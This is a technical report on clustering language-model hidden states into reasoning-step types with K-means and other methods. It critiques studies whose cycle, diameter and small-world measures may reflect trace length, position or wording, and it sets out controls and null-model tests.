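For very large datasets, mini-batch K-means updates the centroids from a small random sample at a time. Each centroid moves to the running average of all the vectors assigned to it so far, so it moves less as more vectors are assigned. *Clustering*, a guide from the scikit-learn software library, describes the results as generally only slightly worse than the full algorithm's. Okcu and colleagues used this version with K = 12 on sentence averages that they had scaled to unit length.

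Scaling the vectors to unit length makes the squared distance between any two of them equal to 2 minus twice their cosine similarity, so K-means groups them by direction. The spherical variant also scales each centroid to unit length after every update, because the mean of unit vectors that point in different directions is shorter than 1. Suppose a tight cluster has a centroid of length 0.9, a diffuse one has a centroid of length 0.5, and a sentence has a cosine similarity of 0.6 to both. Ordinary K-means puts the sentence in the diffuse cluster, because its squared distance to that centroid is 0.65, compared with 0.73 for the tight cluster. The spherical variant treats the two clusters as equally close. Neither version tests whether the directions form separate groups.

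### Two clusters from a single group

If the data have at least K distinct points, reaching the lowest J requires all K centroids. If a solution used fewer, some cluster would contain two different points, and moving an unused centroid onto one of them would lower J.

The standard normal distribution, the familiar bell curve with mean 0 and variance 1, shows how convincing the result can look. It has one peak and no gap. With K = 2, K-means cuts it at zero and places the centroids at the means of the two halves, which are

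±√(2/π) ≈ ±0.80

The variance of the centroids is 0.80² ≈ 0.64, so the split "explains" 64% of the variance. With K = 4, the figure rises to 88%. A researcher who saw only these percentages could easily conclude that the clusters capture most of the structure in the data, even though the data form a single hump.

In d independent dimensions with variance 1 each, the total variance is d. Two centroids can still explain only 0.64 units of it, because they divide the data along only one direction, so their share is 64%/d, or 32% in two dimensions and 6.4% in ten. Sequence vectors vary more in some directions than in others, so the share can be much higher. In Liu and Shu's DeBERTa vectors, one direction held 32% of the variance. If the data were normally distributed along that direction, cutting them in half there would explain about 20% of the total variance, even without any groups.

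Real groups may explain a smaller share of the variance. For example, suppose two equal groups in 100 dimensions each have variance 1 in every dimension, and their centres are 4 apart. A cut halfway between the centres misplaces only about 2% of the points, but separating the groups explains just 4% of the variance. A high share of explained variance therefore mainly indicates that the data are stretched along a few directions.

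### Large groups split, small groups merge

Even when real groups exist, K-means may split one large, spread-out group instead of separating two small groups that are close together, because the split can lower J more. Splitting a normally distributed group of N points with variance σ² along one direction lowers J by about 0.64Nσ². Separating two tight groups of n points each, whose centres are a distance D apart, lowers J by nD²/2.

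Suppose a dataset contains 1,000 points with variance 9 and, far away from them, two tight groups of 50 points whose centres are 4 apart. There are three groups, so a researcher might reasonably choose K = 3. Two centroids are enough to put one on the large group and one midway between the small groups. The third centroid could go to either place:

- Splitting the large group saves 0.637 × 1,000 × 9 ≈ 5,700.
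- Separating the two small groups saves 50 × 4² / 2 = 400.

K-means therefore cuts the large group in half and leaves the small ones merged. The small groups would have to be about 15 apart before separating them reduced the sum of squared distances as much. Adding one or two more clusters doesn't separate them either. In one dimension, K-means separates the small groups only at K = 6, after it has cut the large group into four pieces. In more dimensions, it can cut the large group into many more pieces first, because splitting along each additional direction with variance 9 reduces the sum further.

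In reasoning traces, the large group might be calculations, which are common and contain many different quantities, or short sentences, whose averages scatter widely. The small groups might be two rare functions, such as checking a result and abandoning an approach. K-means would tend to split the calculations into several clusters and merge the two rare functions into one, though these are often the functions a researcher most wants to tell apart. scikit-learn's documentation therefore recommends K-means for clusters of even size and warns that J works poorly for elongated or irregular shapes.

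### What other methods assume

Other methods define a cluster differently, and each fails in its own way.

| Method | What counts as a cluster | Who sets the number of clusters |
|---|---|---|
| K-means | Points nearest to the same centroid | The researcher |
| Agglomerative, Ward linkage | A branch of a tree of merges, each chosen to raise J the least | The researcher, by cutting the tree |
| HDBSCAN | A dense region with sparser space around it | The algorithm, given a minimum size |
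| Mixture of factor analysers | A centre with a few directions of variation around it | The researcher |
| Recursive K-means | A piece left after repeated cuts | The researcher |

Agglomerative clustering starts with every point in its own cluster and repeatedly merges two clusters. Ward linkage merges the pair that raises J least, so it shares the size bias of K-means. Merging the two small groups above would raise J by 400, and rejoining the two halves of the large group would raise it by 5,700. Single linkage instead merges the clusters with the closest pair of points. It can keep a long, curved group in one cluster, but according to scikit-learn's documentation, it handles noise poorly and tends to produce clusters of very uneven size.

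K-means did better than Ward linkage in an early comparison on language-model vectors. Hawasly, Dalvi and Durrani (2024), in *Scaling up Discovery of Latent Concepts in Deep NLP Models*, clustered vectors of single words, not pooled sequences, from BERT models they had fine-tuned to label words. They set K = 600 and counted a cluster as aligned if at least 95% of its words shared one human-defined label, such as "plural noun". On the same 245,000 words, 60.2% of the K-means clusters aligned with a part of speech, compared with 47.8% of the Ward clusters. The figures were 58.8% and 46.8% for labels of meaning, and a closer 70.5% and 67.2% for a finer grammatical scheme. Ward linkage produced more small clusters and a longer tail of very large ones.

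The two methods differed more in memory use and running time. Agglomerative clustering has to track the distance between every pair of points, about 30 billion pairs for 245,000 words, and it needed 450 gigabytes of memory. K-means handled 906,000 words with 14 gigabytes and took less time. With the larger dataset, the alignment of its clusters with parts of speech rose to 68.3%.

These scores probably overstate how well both methods work, because the extra training had pushed the vectors toward the labels that Hawasly and colleagues used for scoring. In one layer of Llama-2-7B, a general language model without that training, only 27.5% of the K-means clusters aligned with a part of speech. The comparison supports using K-means, which needs less computation and gives similar or better results, but it doesn't show that the unlabelled vectors of a current model fall into K groups.

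### Methods that can leave points out

HDBSCAN looks for regions where points lie close together and keeps those that persist as it raises the density it requires. Points in sparse areas remain unassigned. This makes it a more natural choice than K-means for finding separated groups, but it can leave most of the data unassigned. In *SemEnrich* (2026), a study on training models with medical images and text, HDBSCAN placed only 66,477 of 184,535 sentences from radiology reports (36%) in clusters, while K-means with 5,000 clusters placed all of them. In the maze experiment of Okcu and colleagues, HDBSCAN left 77.1% of the sentence averages unassigned, and the researchers then switched to K-means.

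Even if HDBSCAN leaves a large share of the sentences unassigned, the data may still contain groups, because density is hard to estimate in thousands of dimensions and the result depends on the minimum cluster size. But K-means assigns every sentence to a cluster whether or not groups exist, so its assignments aren't evidence against HDBSCAN's result.

Methods that choose the number of clusters also give different numbers. *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind* (2026) examined embeddings of many language models' answers to open-ended prompts. Across 12 topics, HDBSCAN found 6 to 17 clusters. Spectral clustering, which links neighbouring points and cuts the resulting network where there are few links, gave 4 to 23. A mixture of von Mises–Fisher distributions, a probabilistic relative of spherical K-means, gave 22 to 41 with 128-dimensional vectors and 20 to 52 with 256-dimensional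 ones. The paper's question was whether there were more than two clusters, and every method found more than two, but the results don't identify a natural number of groups.

### Clusters with their own shape

K-means treats every deviation from a centroid as error. A mixture of factor analysers instead gives each cluster a centre μ and a few directions of variation, collected in a matrix W, so that a vector x in the cluster is

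x = μ + Wz + noise

where z contains the vector's position along those directions. One elongated group can then be a single cluster, whereas K-means would need several centroids to cover it. The method also gives each vector a probability of belonging to each cluster.

In *From Directions to Regions*, Shafran, Ronen and colleagues (2026) fitted such mixtures to single-token hidden states from Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-2B. Each fit used 100 million tokens, ten directions per cluster and about 1,000, 8,000 or 32,000 clusters, and started from K-means centroids. On new hidden states, K-means had 1.3 to 1.5 times the reconstruction error of a mixture with the same number of clusters. In three of the four layers tested, even 32,000 K-means centroids did slightly worse than a mixture with 1,000 clusters. The mixture has an advantage because it describes each hidden state by ten numbers as well as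 a cluster. Still, the result suggests that much of the variation within a region follows a few directions, and that K-means uses many centroids to cover it.

Some clusters contained a single word in different contexts, such as "National", and others covered a broad theme, such as film genres. As the number of clusters grew, most of Gemma's became narrow, while most of Llama's stayed broad even at 32,000. A theme such as emotions often spanned several neighbouring clusters, so one should not expect a one-to-one match between clusters and concepts.

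Shafran and colleagues also tested where Gemma stores the information it uses, by editing parts of its hidden states and measuring whether its answers changed as intended. For the continent, country or language associated with a place, editing only the centres worked about as well as editing with the full mixture. But for the position of the right answer in a multiple-choice question, accuracy fell from 80% to 39% when they edited only the centres. The rest of the information was in the variation within clusters, which a K-means label doesn't record. So a study of reasoning that uses only these labels could miss a functional difference, even if its clusters are otherwise sensible.

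Mixtures of factor analysers return as many clusters as the researcher requests, and they assign an unusual vector to some cluster even if none fits. They also need a lot of data. In gpt-oss-20b, modelling ten directions of variation adds 28,800 parameters per cluster, far too many to estimate reliably from a few hundred averaged sentence vectors unless the researcher first reduces the number of dimensions.

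### Cutting again, or merging afterward

Recursive K-means first makes a few clusters and then repeatedly splits them in two. It is efficient for large K, because each split uses only part of the data, and it produces a tree that looks like a taxonomy. But it never undoes an early split, and it can split a cluster that has no subgroups, just as it splits a normal distribution.

K-means had mixed results on single tokens from Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. Five rounds of splitting every cluster in two turned the initial 64 clusters into 2,048. A cluster of nouns split into physical things and social or abstract ones, and then into objects, spaces, concepts and groups. But when a cluster of verbs split, "is", "was", "are" and "be" appeared on both sides. A language model could tell 20 snippets from one cluster apart from 20 snippets from different clusters about 97% of the time. These snippets were the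 ones closest to each centroid, roughly the top 0.01% when there were 64 clusters, so the score is weak evidence about typical members.

The opposite approach is to make too many clusters with K-means and then merge them, which can partly restore large groups that K-means has split. In the one-dimensional version of the earlier example, with K = 6, the four centroids in the large group are about 3 apart and those of the small groups are 4 apart. Repeatedly merging the closest neighbours would reassemble the large group before joining the small ones, although a different merging rule could easily fail.

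Ustaomeroglu and Qu (2026), in *Understanding, Predicting, and Steering LLM Behavior via Representational Effective Theory*, used this approach on mathematical reasoning by gpt-oss-20b. They trained a small network to compress all the hidden states up to each token, at one middle layer, into a vector of 128 numbers from which a second network could predict the next token's vector. This compression replaced averaging hidden states over sentences. K-means with K = 64 grouped the vectors, and agglomerative clustering merged the 64 centroids into 12 groups. Another language model named the groups from example passages. In one trace, gpt-oss-20b moved from restating the problem to a long stretch of algebra, interrupted by passages from a group that contained remarks such as "Wait, we already added 6", and later to short bursts of verification.

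When Ustaomeroglu and Qu applied the same steps to the raw hidden states, the groups switched at seemingly arbitrary tokens and mostly reflected individual words. The difference came from the vectors, and part of it follows from how they trained the compressing network. That training favours information that changes slowly, so it would tend to produce long, stable stretches anyway. The compressed vectors also summarise everything up to the current token, so they could encode how far the trace has progressed. A group that appears mainly near the start or the end may therefore be coherent because of its position.

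## Clusters of reasoning steps and the effects of length, position and wording

Cluster labels turn a reasoning trace into a short string, such as A, A, B, C, B, and researchers compare these strings to learn how models reason. Minegishi and colleagues concluded from such strings that reasoning models return to earlier kinds of step more often, and range more widely, than the models they come from. But the string also depends on the length of the trace and on the position and wording of each step. Each of these is a possible confound because it could produce the same pattern even if the steps in a cluster share no function.

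### From a trace to a graph

Wang, Amayuelas and colleagues built a precursor to these graphs in *Understanding the Reasoning Ability of Language Models* (2024) to generate extra training data. They took worked solutions to problems and, after each step, averaged the last layer's hidden states over the question and all the steps so far. They grouped these averages with K-means, and each cluster became a node in a graph. To write a new training text, they started at a random step, copied some of the steps that followed it, jumped to a random step in the same cluster as the last one copied, and continued from there.

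Llama 2 7B was trained on such texts for 500 rounds and then on the original solutions for 2,000. It averaged 47.7% accuracy on five datasets, compared with 44.8% after 2,500 rounds on the original solutions alone. The gain depended on K. On the three mathematics datasets, average accuracy was 39.6% with 100 clusters but 36.7% with 200, the same as without the extra texts. This suggests that the clusters can be useful, at least for one value of K.

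This is weak evidence that the clusters are functions, partly because each vector is a running average over the question and all the steps so far. If a question has 100 tokens and each step has 20, the average after the fifth step covers 200 tokens, 180 of which were also in the average after the fourth. The vectors therefore mostly reflect the question and the earlier steps. Wang and colleagues' "Baseline" cluster contains 180/3 = 60, 40 − 16 = 24 and 18 × 3 = 54. The operations differ, but each example comes before another calculation, so the cluster could reflect either the function of working out a starting quantity or the steps' position in the solution.

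Minegishi and colleagues averaged over each step alone, which removes the overlap, and used the graph to describe the model itself. They ran K-means on the step averages from all the problems in a dataset. For each trace, they drew an arrow from each step's cluster to the next step's, with a length equal to the distance between the two centroids. They compared reasoning models of 1.5 to 32 billion parameters with their base models on school problems (GSM8K), harder problems (MATH500) and competition problems (AIME 2024).

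| Measure | What it records for a trace | 32B reasoning model compared with its base model |
|---|---|---|
| Cycle detection | Whether the trace returns to a cluster after leaving it | More traces with cycles, at every layer tested and on all three datasets |
| Cycle count | The most return visits to any one cluster | Higher, at about five per trace |
| Diameter | The longest of the shortest routes between two clusters | Larger on all three datasets |
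| Small-world index | Whether neighbouring clusters are densely linked while routes stay short | About six times as high |

Cycles also became more common as the problems got harder. Among the four sizes of Qwen-based model, the largest had the best accuracy on AIME 2024, the most return visits and the largest diameter. The researchers also fine-tuned a 32-billion-parameter model on two versions of a 1,000-example dataset. The version known to give better results (56.7% on AIME 2024, against 50.0%) also produced larger diameters. They suggest using such measures to choose training data.

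### How many cycles chance would produce

A longer trace has more opportunities to return to a cluster. A simple calculation, original to this report, estimates the size of this effect. Suppose every step falls at random into one of K equally likely clusters. A trace of T steps has (T − 1)(T − 2)/2 pairs of steps that aren't next to each other, and each pair shares a cluster with probability 1/K. With K = 200, a 10-step trace has 36 such pairs and an expected 0.18 matches, while a 50-step trace has 1,176 pairs and an expected 5.9 matches. The table gives the chance that a trace returns to a cluster at least once after leaving it.

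| Steps in the trace | K = 200 | K = 100 | K = 50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 17% | 31% | 53% |
| 20 | 58% | 84% | 98% |
| 50 | 99.8% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |

These random traces contain no reasoning, yet the longer ones almost always have a cycle. A model could therefore score higher on cycle detection just by writing more steps. The written solutions in GSM8K's training set average 3.7 steps, according to Wang and colleagues, and four random steps would produce a cycle only 1.5% of the time. If a base model writes solutions of about that length, its graphs will look acyclic however it reasons.

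Length could also explain why harder problems produce more cycles. *SARL* reports that Qwen3-4B, before extra training, wrote an average of 4,183 tokens per response on MATH500 and 7,728 on AIME 2025.

In their appendices, Minegishi and colleagues report that the reasoning model had more cycles than the base model on GSM8K with 50, 100 and 200 clusters. The result therefore doesn't depend on one choice of K, but longer traces would also have more cycles at all three values, and the paper reports no comparison between traces of equal length. The paper is also inconsistent about what counts as a cycle. The text excludes repeats in adjacent steps, but the code sketch in the appendix stops at the first repeated label of any kind. Unless an earlier part of the program merges adjacent repeats, two calculations in a row would count as a cycle.

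The authors have a reasonable case that the cycles reflect more than length. They connect the cycles to the "aha moment", when a model reconsiders an earlier answer, and one of their clusters contains steps beginning with "Wait". They don't treat all cycles as good reasoning. Every trace from the 14-billion-parameter model had a cycle, but that model was less accurate than the largest one, and they attribute this to its switching between languages. The cycle count is also hard to explain by uniform chance, because with 200 equally likely clusters, a trace would need roughly 300 steps before its most visited cluster typically had five return visits.

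But steps about one problem share names, quantities and a topic, so a trace probably uses far fewer than 200 clusters. If it used 20, about 50 random steps would be enough for five return visits. AIME 2024 has 30 problems, so if K-means sorts the steps by topic, each problem would have between six and seven clusters on average. Ten random steps among seven clusters would contain a cycle more than 99% of the time.

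Traces may also be longer because the model returns to earlier work. Going back to check a result adds steps, so correcting for length would then remove some of the behaviour of interest. Still, showing that reasoning models have a distinctive structure takes more than showing that they write more. A fair test would compare the models over the same number of steps. Another option could be to shuffle the labels within each trace, which keeps its length and mix of clusters, and check whether the real order contains more returns than the shuffled one.

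### Diameter and the small-world index

The diameter depends on length even more directly. If a trace never returns to a cluster, its graph is a chain, and the diameter is the sum of the lengths of all the arrows. With an average distance of 20 between successive centroids, a chain of 10 steps has a diameter of 180 and a chain of 20 steps has one of 380. Return visits create shortcuts, so the diameter grows more slowly in real traces.

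The diameter also depends on the scale of the hidden states. Minegishi and colleagues found larger diameters in deeper layers and interpreted them as broader exploration. Length can't explain this difference, because each trace has the same number of steps at every layer, but scale could. Hidden states usually grow as successive layers add to them, which increases the distances between them. Dividing each diameter by the average distance between centroids at that layer would remove the effect of scale, which may also differ between the base and reasoning models.

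The small-world index combines two quantities. The clustering coefficient C is the share of a cluster's neighbours that are also linked to each other, averaged over clusters, and L is the average length of the shortest routes. The index compares both with a random graph:

S = (C / C_rand) / (L / L_rand), with C_rand = k/(N − 1) and L_rand = ln N / ln k

where N is the number of clusters in the trace's graph and k is their average number of neighbours. A chain contains no triangles, so C and S are both zero until the trace revisits a cluster. The index is therefore not independent evidence alongside the cycles. It also rises with the number of clusters visited. If C and k stay the same while N goes from 11 to 41, C_rand falls to a quarter of its value and C / C_rand quadruples.

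Another problem is that the appendix's code measures L in distances between hidden states, whereas L_rand counts links. Doubling every hidden state would halve S without changing the model's route through the clusters. The sixfold difference between the reasoning and base models therefore can't be read as a difference in structure until someone repeats the comparison with link counts and traces of equal length.

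### Vectors that record how far the trace has gone

Position can enter through the vectors themselves. *Explainable Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* represents a step by the eigenvalues of a matrix that accumulates over the trace. Let X_t be the matrix whose rows are the hidden states of the tokens in step t, after a projection to 128 numbers each. The running total is

G_t = G_{t−1} + X_tᵀX_t

and the 64 largest eigenvalues of G_t form the vector for step t. They measure how much squared length the hidden states have built up along their strongest directions. K-means with K = 5 then groups the steps.

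None of these eigenvalues can ever fall as the trace continues. For any direction v of length 1,

vᵀG_t v = vᵀG_{t−1} v + ‖X_t v‖²

and the last term is a squared length, so it can't be negative. The largest eigenvalue is the maximum of vᵀGv over all directions. If the value for every direction rises or stays the same, so does the maximum. The argument extends to the others, because the i-th largest eigenvalue is the highest floor that vᵀGv can have over all the directions in some i-dimensional subspace, and adding a step can't lower any such floor.

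Suppose a step has two tokens with hidden states (3, 0) and (0, 1), so its eigenvalues are 9 and 1. If the model wrote four more steps with the same hidden states, the vectors for the five steps would be (9, 1), (18, 2), (27, 3), (36, 4) and (45, 5). K-means with K = 2 would divide these identical steps into early and late. The eigenvalues of G_t add up to the total squared length of all the hidden states so far. If those states have similar lengths, the sum is roughly proportional to the number of tokens written.

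The paper names its clusters by reading their steps, with labels such as "problem framing" and "answer synthesis". It then validates the names by the average position of each cluster's steps. That can't confirm the names independently, because the vectors already encode position. The averages for the Llama model look much like what position alone would produce:

| Dataset | Earliest cluster | Second | Third | Fourth | Latest |
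|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SocialIQA (social situations) | 1.16 | 1.58 | 2.14 | 3.09 | 6.47 |
| CSQA (common-sense questions) | 1.18 | 1.65 | 2.07 | 3.06 | 6.46 |
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 1.17 | 1.56 | 2.06 | 3.15 | 6.50 |

The paper treats recurring patterns across domains as a sign that the clusters are robust. But social questions and arithmetic problems are unlikely to need the same five functions at the same average positions, to within a tenth of a step. Clusters that mainly reflect how far along a trace each step is would easily produce this match. The cluster names also fit the order badly, since on SocialIQA "answer synthesis" comes third and "scenario description" fourth.

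A simulation has the same weakness. The paper estimated how often each cluster follows each other cluster and generated artificial traces from those frequencies. The clusters appeared in the same order as in the real traces for seven of nine combinations of model and dataset. Any division of the traces into early, middle and late steps would tend to pass that test.

*How Hard Does It Think?* reuses these vectors and interprets the clusters as stages, from setup through retrieval of facts to synthesis. Its main quantity, "reasoning energy", measures how much the relations among a step's tokens change from layer to layer. This measure doesn't depend on the clusters, but the conclusion that some functions need more energy than others does. On GSM8K, for example, Phi-4-mini's energy was relatively high in early clusters and lowest in the final one. This could be a difference between setup and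 synthesis, or only between early and late steps.

The paper also used energy, cluster statistics and token count together to predict wrong answers, and compared the F1 score with that of token count alone. F1 runs from 0 to 1 and falls with both missed errors and false alarms. On GSM8K, the full set of features scored 0.532 for the Llama model, compared with 0.514 for token count alone, and the gap was larger for Gemma, at 0.293 to 0.200. For Llama, the two tied at 0.900 on HotpotQA, and token count alone did better on StrategyQA, by 0.580 to 0.491. The features evidently contain some information beyond length in some settings, but the comparison doesn't show whether it comes from the clusters.

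### Rewarding the shape of a trace

In *The Shape of Reasoning*, Tan, Lee and colleagues (2025) tested whether the shape of a reasoning trace predicts its quality, measured by how closely the trace matches an expert's solution. They used competition problems from 2020 to 2025 and computed the graph measures of Minegishi and colleagues, but from the vectors of a separate text-embedding model. Across eight models, the graph measures explained an average of 6.4% of the variation in quality, or 3.2% after a correction for the number of measures. Features that describe the loops and gaps in the set of step vectors explained 23.6%, or 11.2% after the correction. The graph measures therefore predicted quality only weakly, at least when computed from text embeddings.

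*TRACES* (2026) found more loops in incorrect reasoning traces across the models it tested. It labels steps by type instead of clustering them, and counts how often a model goes back and forth between constructing an answer and verifying it. Incorrect traces could have more loops just because a stuck model keeps writing, so this result needs a control for length as much as the favourable ones do.

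*What Characterizes Effective Reasoning?* (2025) had a language model draw each trace as a graph, with failed attempts marked and an arrow wherever one step uses another. According to *SARL*, the paper's main finding was that the share of abandoned branches predicted correctness better than the trace's length or the amount of self-review. These arrows carry more information than arrows that only record which cluster came next.

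*SARL* goes a step further and rewards a model in training for the shape of its graphs. It clusters the steps of each response separately, using text embeddings, and for mathematics it sets K to about the square root of the number of steps. The reward is

R = C/2 + 1/(1 + L)

where C is the clustering coefficient and L is the average number of links on the shortest route between two clusters. The reward is highest when every cluster is linked to every other.

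A random trace can receive most of this reward. If 100 steps fell at random into 10 equally likely clusters, about 86% of the possible pairs of clusters would be linked, giving C ≈ 0.86, L ≈ 1.14 and R ≈ 0.90. A trace that finished with each cluster before moving to the next would form a chain and receive only 0.21. Short traces also have an advantage, because nine steps give only three clusters, and a trace that links all three receives the full reward of 1.

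Choosing the highest-reward response from 256 that Qwen3-4B generated for each AIME 2025 problem gave 50% accuracy, compared with 23% for a random choice. No selection method could have done better, because only half of the problems had any correct response. This is strong evidence that the reward tracked correctness on those problems, but it isn't clear why. The number of steps affects the reward, so choosing the shortest finished response would be an informative comparison.

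Training with the reward raised average accuracy on four mathematics tests from 64.5% to 72.2%, slightly above the 71.7% from training with known answers. But two other rewards that use neither known answers nor graphs reached 71.5% and 71.1%, and each figure comes from a single run, so the mathematics results don't show that the graph's shape caused the gain. Open-ended tasks provide stronger evidence. With the same training algorithm, the graph-based reward raised the score from 29.9 to 39.0, while one of the other two lowered it slightly, to 29.2. Responses also became about 15% shorter, so a reward for brevity would be a useful control. Even if the graph's shape did cause the gains, a useful training signal need not correspond to functions inside the model.

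### Separating function from position and length

A step's position is easy to predict from hidden states, even when the vectors don't accumulate. In *LLM Reasoning as Trajectories*, Sun, Dong and colleagues (2026) trained classifiers on the hidden state of the single token before each numbered step in three versions of Llama 3.1 8B. The classifiers distinguished the first step from the others with over 99% accuracy at every layer. For the instruction-tuned version, classifiers trained on numbered steps also reached 83% to 93% accuracy, each at its best layer, on responses without a prescribed format. The researchers take this as a sign that the model tracks its progress through a problem. If so, K-means could group steps by progress alone.

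A small invented trace of four calculations and four checks shows how to test for this. The first number in each vector is twice the step's position, and the second is 1 for a calculation and 5 for a check.

| Position | Function | Vector | Cluster (K = 2) | Second number after removing position |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Calculation | (2, 1) | A | −0.3 |
| 2 | Calculation | (4, 1) | A | −0.8 |
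| 3 | Check | (6, 5) | A | 2.7 |
| 4 | Calculation | (8, 1) | A | −1.8 |
| 5 | Check | (10, 5) | B | 1.8 |
| 6 | Calculation | (12, 1) | B | −2.7 |
| 7 | Check | (14, 5) | B | 0.8 |
| 8 | Check | (16, 5) | B | 0.3 |

Cluster A contains three calculations and one check, and cluster B contains three checks and one calculation. A reader would probably name the clusters "calculating" and "checking", and the names would fit six of the eight steps.

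The simplest control is to cluster the confound by itself. K-means on the positions 1 to 8 alone also separates steps 1–4 from steps 5–8. The adjusted Rand index measures agreement between two clusterings and is 1 when they are identical and about 0 when they agree only by chance. The index is 1 between the vector clusters and the position clusters, but only 0.125 between the vector clusters and the true functions. The researcher can also cluster the steps by token count, which matters because short sequences have noisier averages.

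Researchers can also try to remove the confound with regression. They fit a straight line that predicts each number in the vector from position, subtract the prediction and cluster what remains. In the example, the line predicts the first number perfectly, so subtracting the prediction leaves zero. The second number rises by an average of 0.48 per position, because checks tend to come later, and subtracting this trend gives the last column of the table. K-means now puts all four calculations in one cluster and all four checks in the other.

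The correction also removed some of the difference between the functions. The average gap between checks and calculations in the second number shrank from 4 to 2.8, and steps 1 and 8 ended up close together despite their different functions. If every calculation had come before every check, the correction would have removed more of the difference, and no statistical method could have fully separated function from position. A straight line also misses nonlinear effects, such as a first step that differs from all the others.

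Matching does not assume a straight line. Steps 2 and 3 are neighbours with different functions, as are steps 4 and 5, and steps 6 and 7. Within each pair, the first number differs by only 2, while the second differs by the full 4. The drawback is that steps 1 and 8 drop out of the comparison. With more data, the researcher can stratify by dividing the steps into bands of similar position or length and clustering within each band. Okcu and colleagues used the same principle when they compared sentences from matching positions in their maze traces.

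However, bands can introduce a new confound. *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (2026) measures how often an error in a chain of reasoning carries through to the answer. Overall, the rate was 33.5% for errors early in the chain, 27.4% for those in the middle and 22.5% for those near the end. But among errors with three or four steps still to go, the rates were 29.4%, 23.1% and 30.6%, so late errors looked the most harmful. In that band, late errors tended to come from short chains, which were typical of harder tasks where errors spread more often anyway. Fixing the number of remaining steps had changed the mix of tasks. Banding reasoning steps by position creates a similar problem, because only long traces have a fortieth step, and long traces often come from hard problems. Matching on the problem as well is safer.

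### Separating function from topic and wording

To control for topic, the researcher can average the vectors of all the steps written for a problem and subtract that average from each step's vector before clustering. This removes average differences between problems, but it can also hide a function that only some problems need. A useful first check is to count the problems that contribute to each cluster, because a cluster with steps from only one problem is more likely to reflect a topic than a general function.

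Wording is the hardest confound to remove, because people recognise a step's function by reading its words. A natural test is to count how often each word appears in each step, run K-means on those counts, and compare the resulting clusters with the ones from the hidden states. If they match, the hidden states add nothing to the grouping beyond what word counts provide.

Jeong, Hwang and colleagues (2026), in *Beneath the Surface of Chains-of-Thought*, made this kind of comparison with classifiers instead of K-means. GPT-5 divided mathematical reasoning traces into passages and labelled each with one of eight operations, such as recalling a formula, deduction or arithmetic. The scores below show how well a classifier picked out each operation, averaged over the eight. They use the same ranking measure as Agarwal's comparison of pooling rules, in which guessing gives 0.5.

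| Information available to the classifier | Qwen3-8B | Gemma4-31B |
|---|---|---|
| Position in the trace | 0.718 | 0.751 |
| Words | 0.849 | 0.802 |
| Mean-pooled hidden states | 0.937 | 0.899 |

Word counts alone improved on guessing by about 80% as much as Qwen's hidden states did, so most of what the hidden states revealed about the operation was also available from vocabulary. The rest could reflect function, or word order and context, which word counts ignore.

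Three further tests check for shortcuts based on wording or position. Jeong and colleagues selected passages with words typical of a different operation, as when a check contains many words from calculations. The classifier for Qwen3-8B still scored 0.919. They also compared passages that shared an operation but little vocabulary with passages that shared vocabulary but not an operation. The typical result favoured the operation in all eight cases, though the evidence was clear in only five. When they restricted the test to steps from similar positions, the scores stayed between 0.916 and 0.973.

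These are among the most thorough controls in this area, and they make it likely that mean-pooled hidden states contain information about operations beyond position and simple vocabulary. The labels are imperfect, since GPT-5 agreed with the majority of human annotators on 76% of a sample of 84 passages. More importantly for clustering, the classifiers learned from labels which directions to use, while K-means has no labels and groups steps by whichever differences are largest. In the eight-step trace, K-means divided the steps by position even though the second number was enough to distinguish every check from the other steps.

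## Testing for groups against data that have none

Controls for position, length and wording help show what a set of clusters reflects, but they don't show that the vectors form separate groups, because K-means produces clusters whether or not the data contain separate groups. Testing for separate groups requires a comparison with data that have none. Utro (2011) notes in *Algorithms for Internal Validation Clustering Measures in the Post Genomic Era* that researchers rarely make this comparison, partly because it takes a lot of computing and partly because they expect their data to have some structure. More often, they report a score for the clustering itself.

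### Scores for choosing K

The silhouette compares a vector's distance to its own cluster with its distance to the next nearest one. If a is the vector's average distance to the other members of its cluster, and b is its average distance to the members of the closest other cluster, its silhouette is

(b − a) / max(a, b)

A vector alone in its cluster gets a silhouette of 0. The researcher runs K-means for several values of K and picks the one with the highest average silhouette.

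The Calinski-Harabasz score compares the spread between clusters with the spread within them. If T is the total squared distance of all N vectors from their overall mean, and J is the total squared distance from their centroids, the score is

[(T − J) / (K − 1)] / [J / (N − K)]

and again the highest value wins. The elbow rule uses J alone. J always falls as K grows, so the researcher plots it and picks the K after which the curve flattens.

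For the six sentences about bottles, the scores are as follows.

| K | J | Average silhouette | Calinski-Harabasz |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 76.2 | undefined | undefined |
| 2 | 25.3 | 0.52 | 8.0 |
| 3 | 5.0 | 0.58 | 21.4 |
| 4 | 2.0 | 0.32 | 24.7 |

The silhouette and the elbow indicate three clusters. The Calinski-Harabasz score indicates four, dropping to 18.8 at K = 5. Using four clusters would separate one calculation from the other two.

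The silhouette and Calinski-Harabasz scores are defined only for two or more clusters, so they cannot identify data that form a single cluster. Some K always scores best, even for data without groups. When K-means cuts points from one normal distribution on a line in half, their average silhouette is about 0.55, nearly as high as the 0.58 in the table. Real groups can score far lower. The two groups in 100 dimensions from the earlier example have an average silhouette of only about 0.04, even though a cut separates them almost perfectly, because noise in so many dimensions makes all distances nearly equal. A silhouette is therefore hard to interpret without knowing what similar data without groups would score.

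Tibshirani, Walther and Hastie (2001), in *Estimating the number of clusters in a data set*, built such a comparison into the choice of K. Their gap statistic compares J on the real data with J on null data, often points spread evenly over a box around the real ones:

Gap(K) = average of log J on the null data − log J on the real data

The researcher picks the smallest K for which Gap(K) is at least Gap(K + 1) minus the standard error of Gap(K + 1). This rule can return K = 1.

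The result depends on how the box is oriented. For many points from a normal distribution on a line, using two centroids instead of one reduces J to 36% of its original value. For null points spread evenly along the line, it reduces J to 25%. J falls further for the null data, so the rule correctly returns one cluster. But suppose the same normal points lie along the diagonal of a plane. The box around them is a square, and two centroids reduce J for null points spread evenly over the square only to 62.5%. J now falls further for the real data, so the rule finds at least two clusters in a single group. Turning the box to follow the diagonal restores the right answer. Sequence vectors usually vary much more in some directions than in others, so an upright box is a poor choice for them, although *A Data-Driven Approach to Estimating the Number of Clusters in Hierarchical Clustering* (2016)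 reports that it often does better than the turned one. According to *A comparison of Gap statistic definitions with and without logarithm function* (2011), earlier studies found that the gap statistic tends to overestimate the number of clusters and can fail when clusters differ in density.

### The test step by step

The general test, which Utro sets out as an algorithm, works with any score and any null model.

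1. Choose a statistic that measures how clustered the data are, such as the average silhouette.
2. Build a null model that resembles the real data but has no groups.
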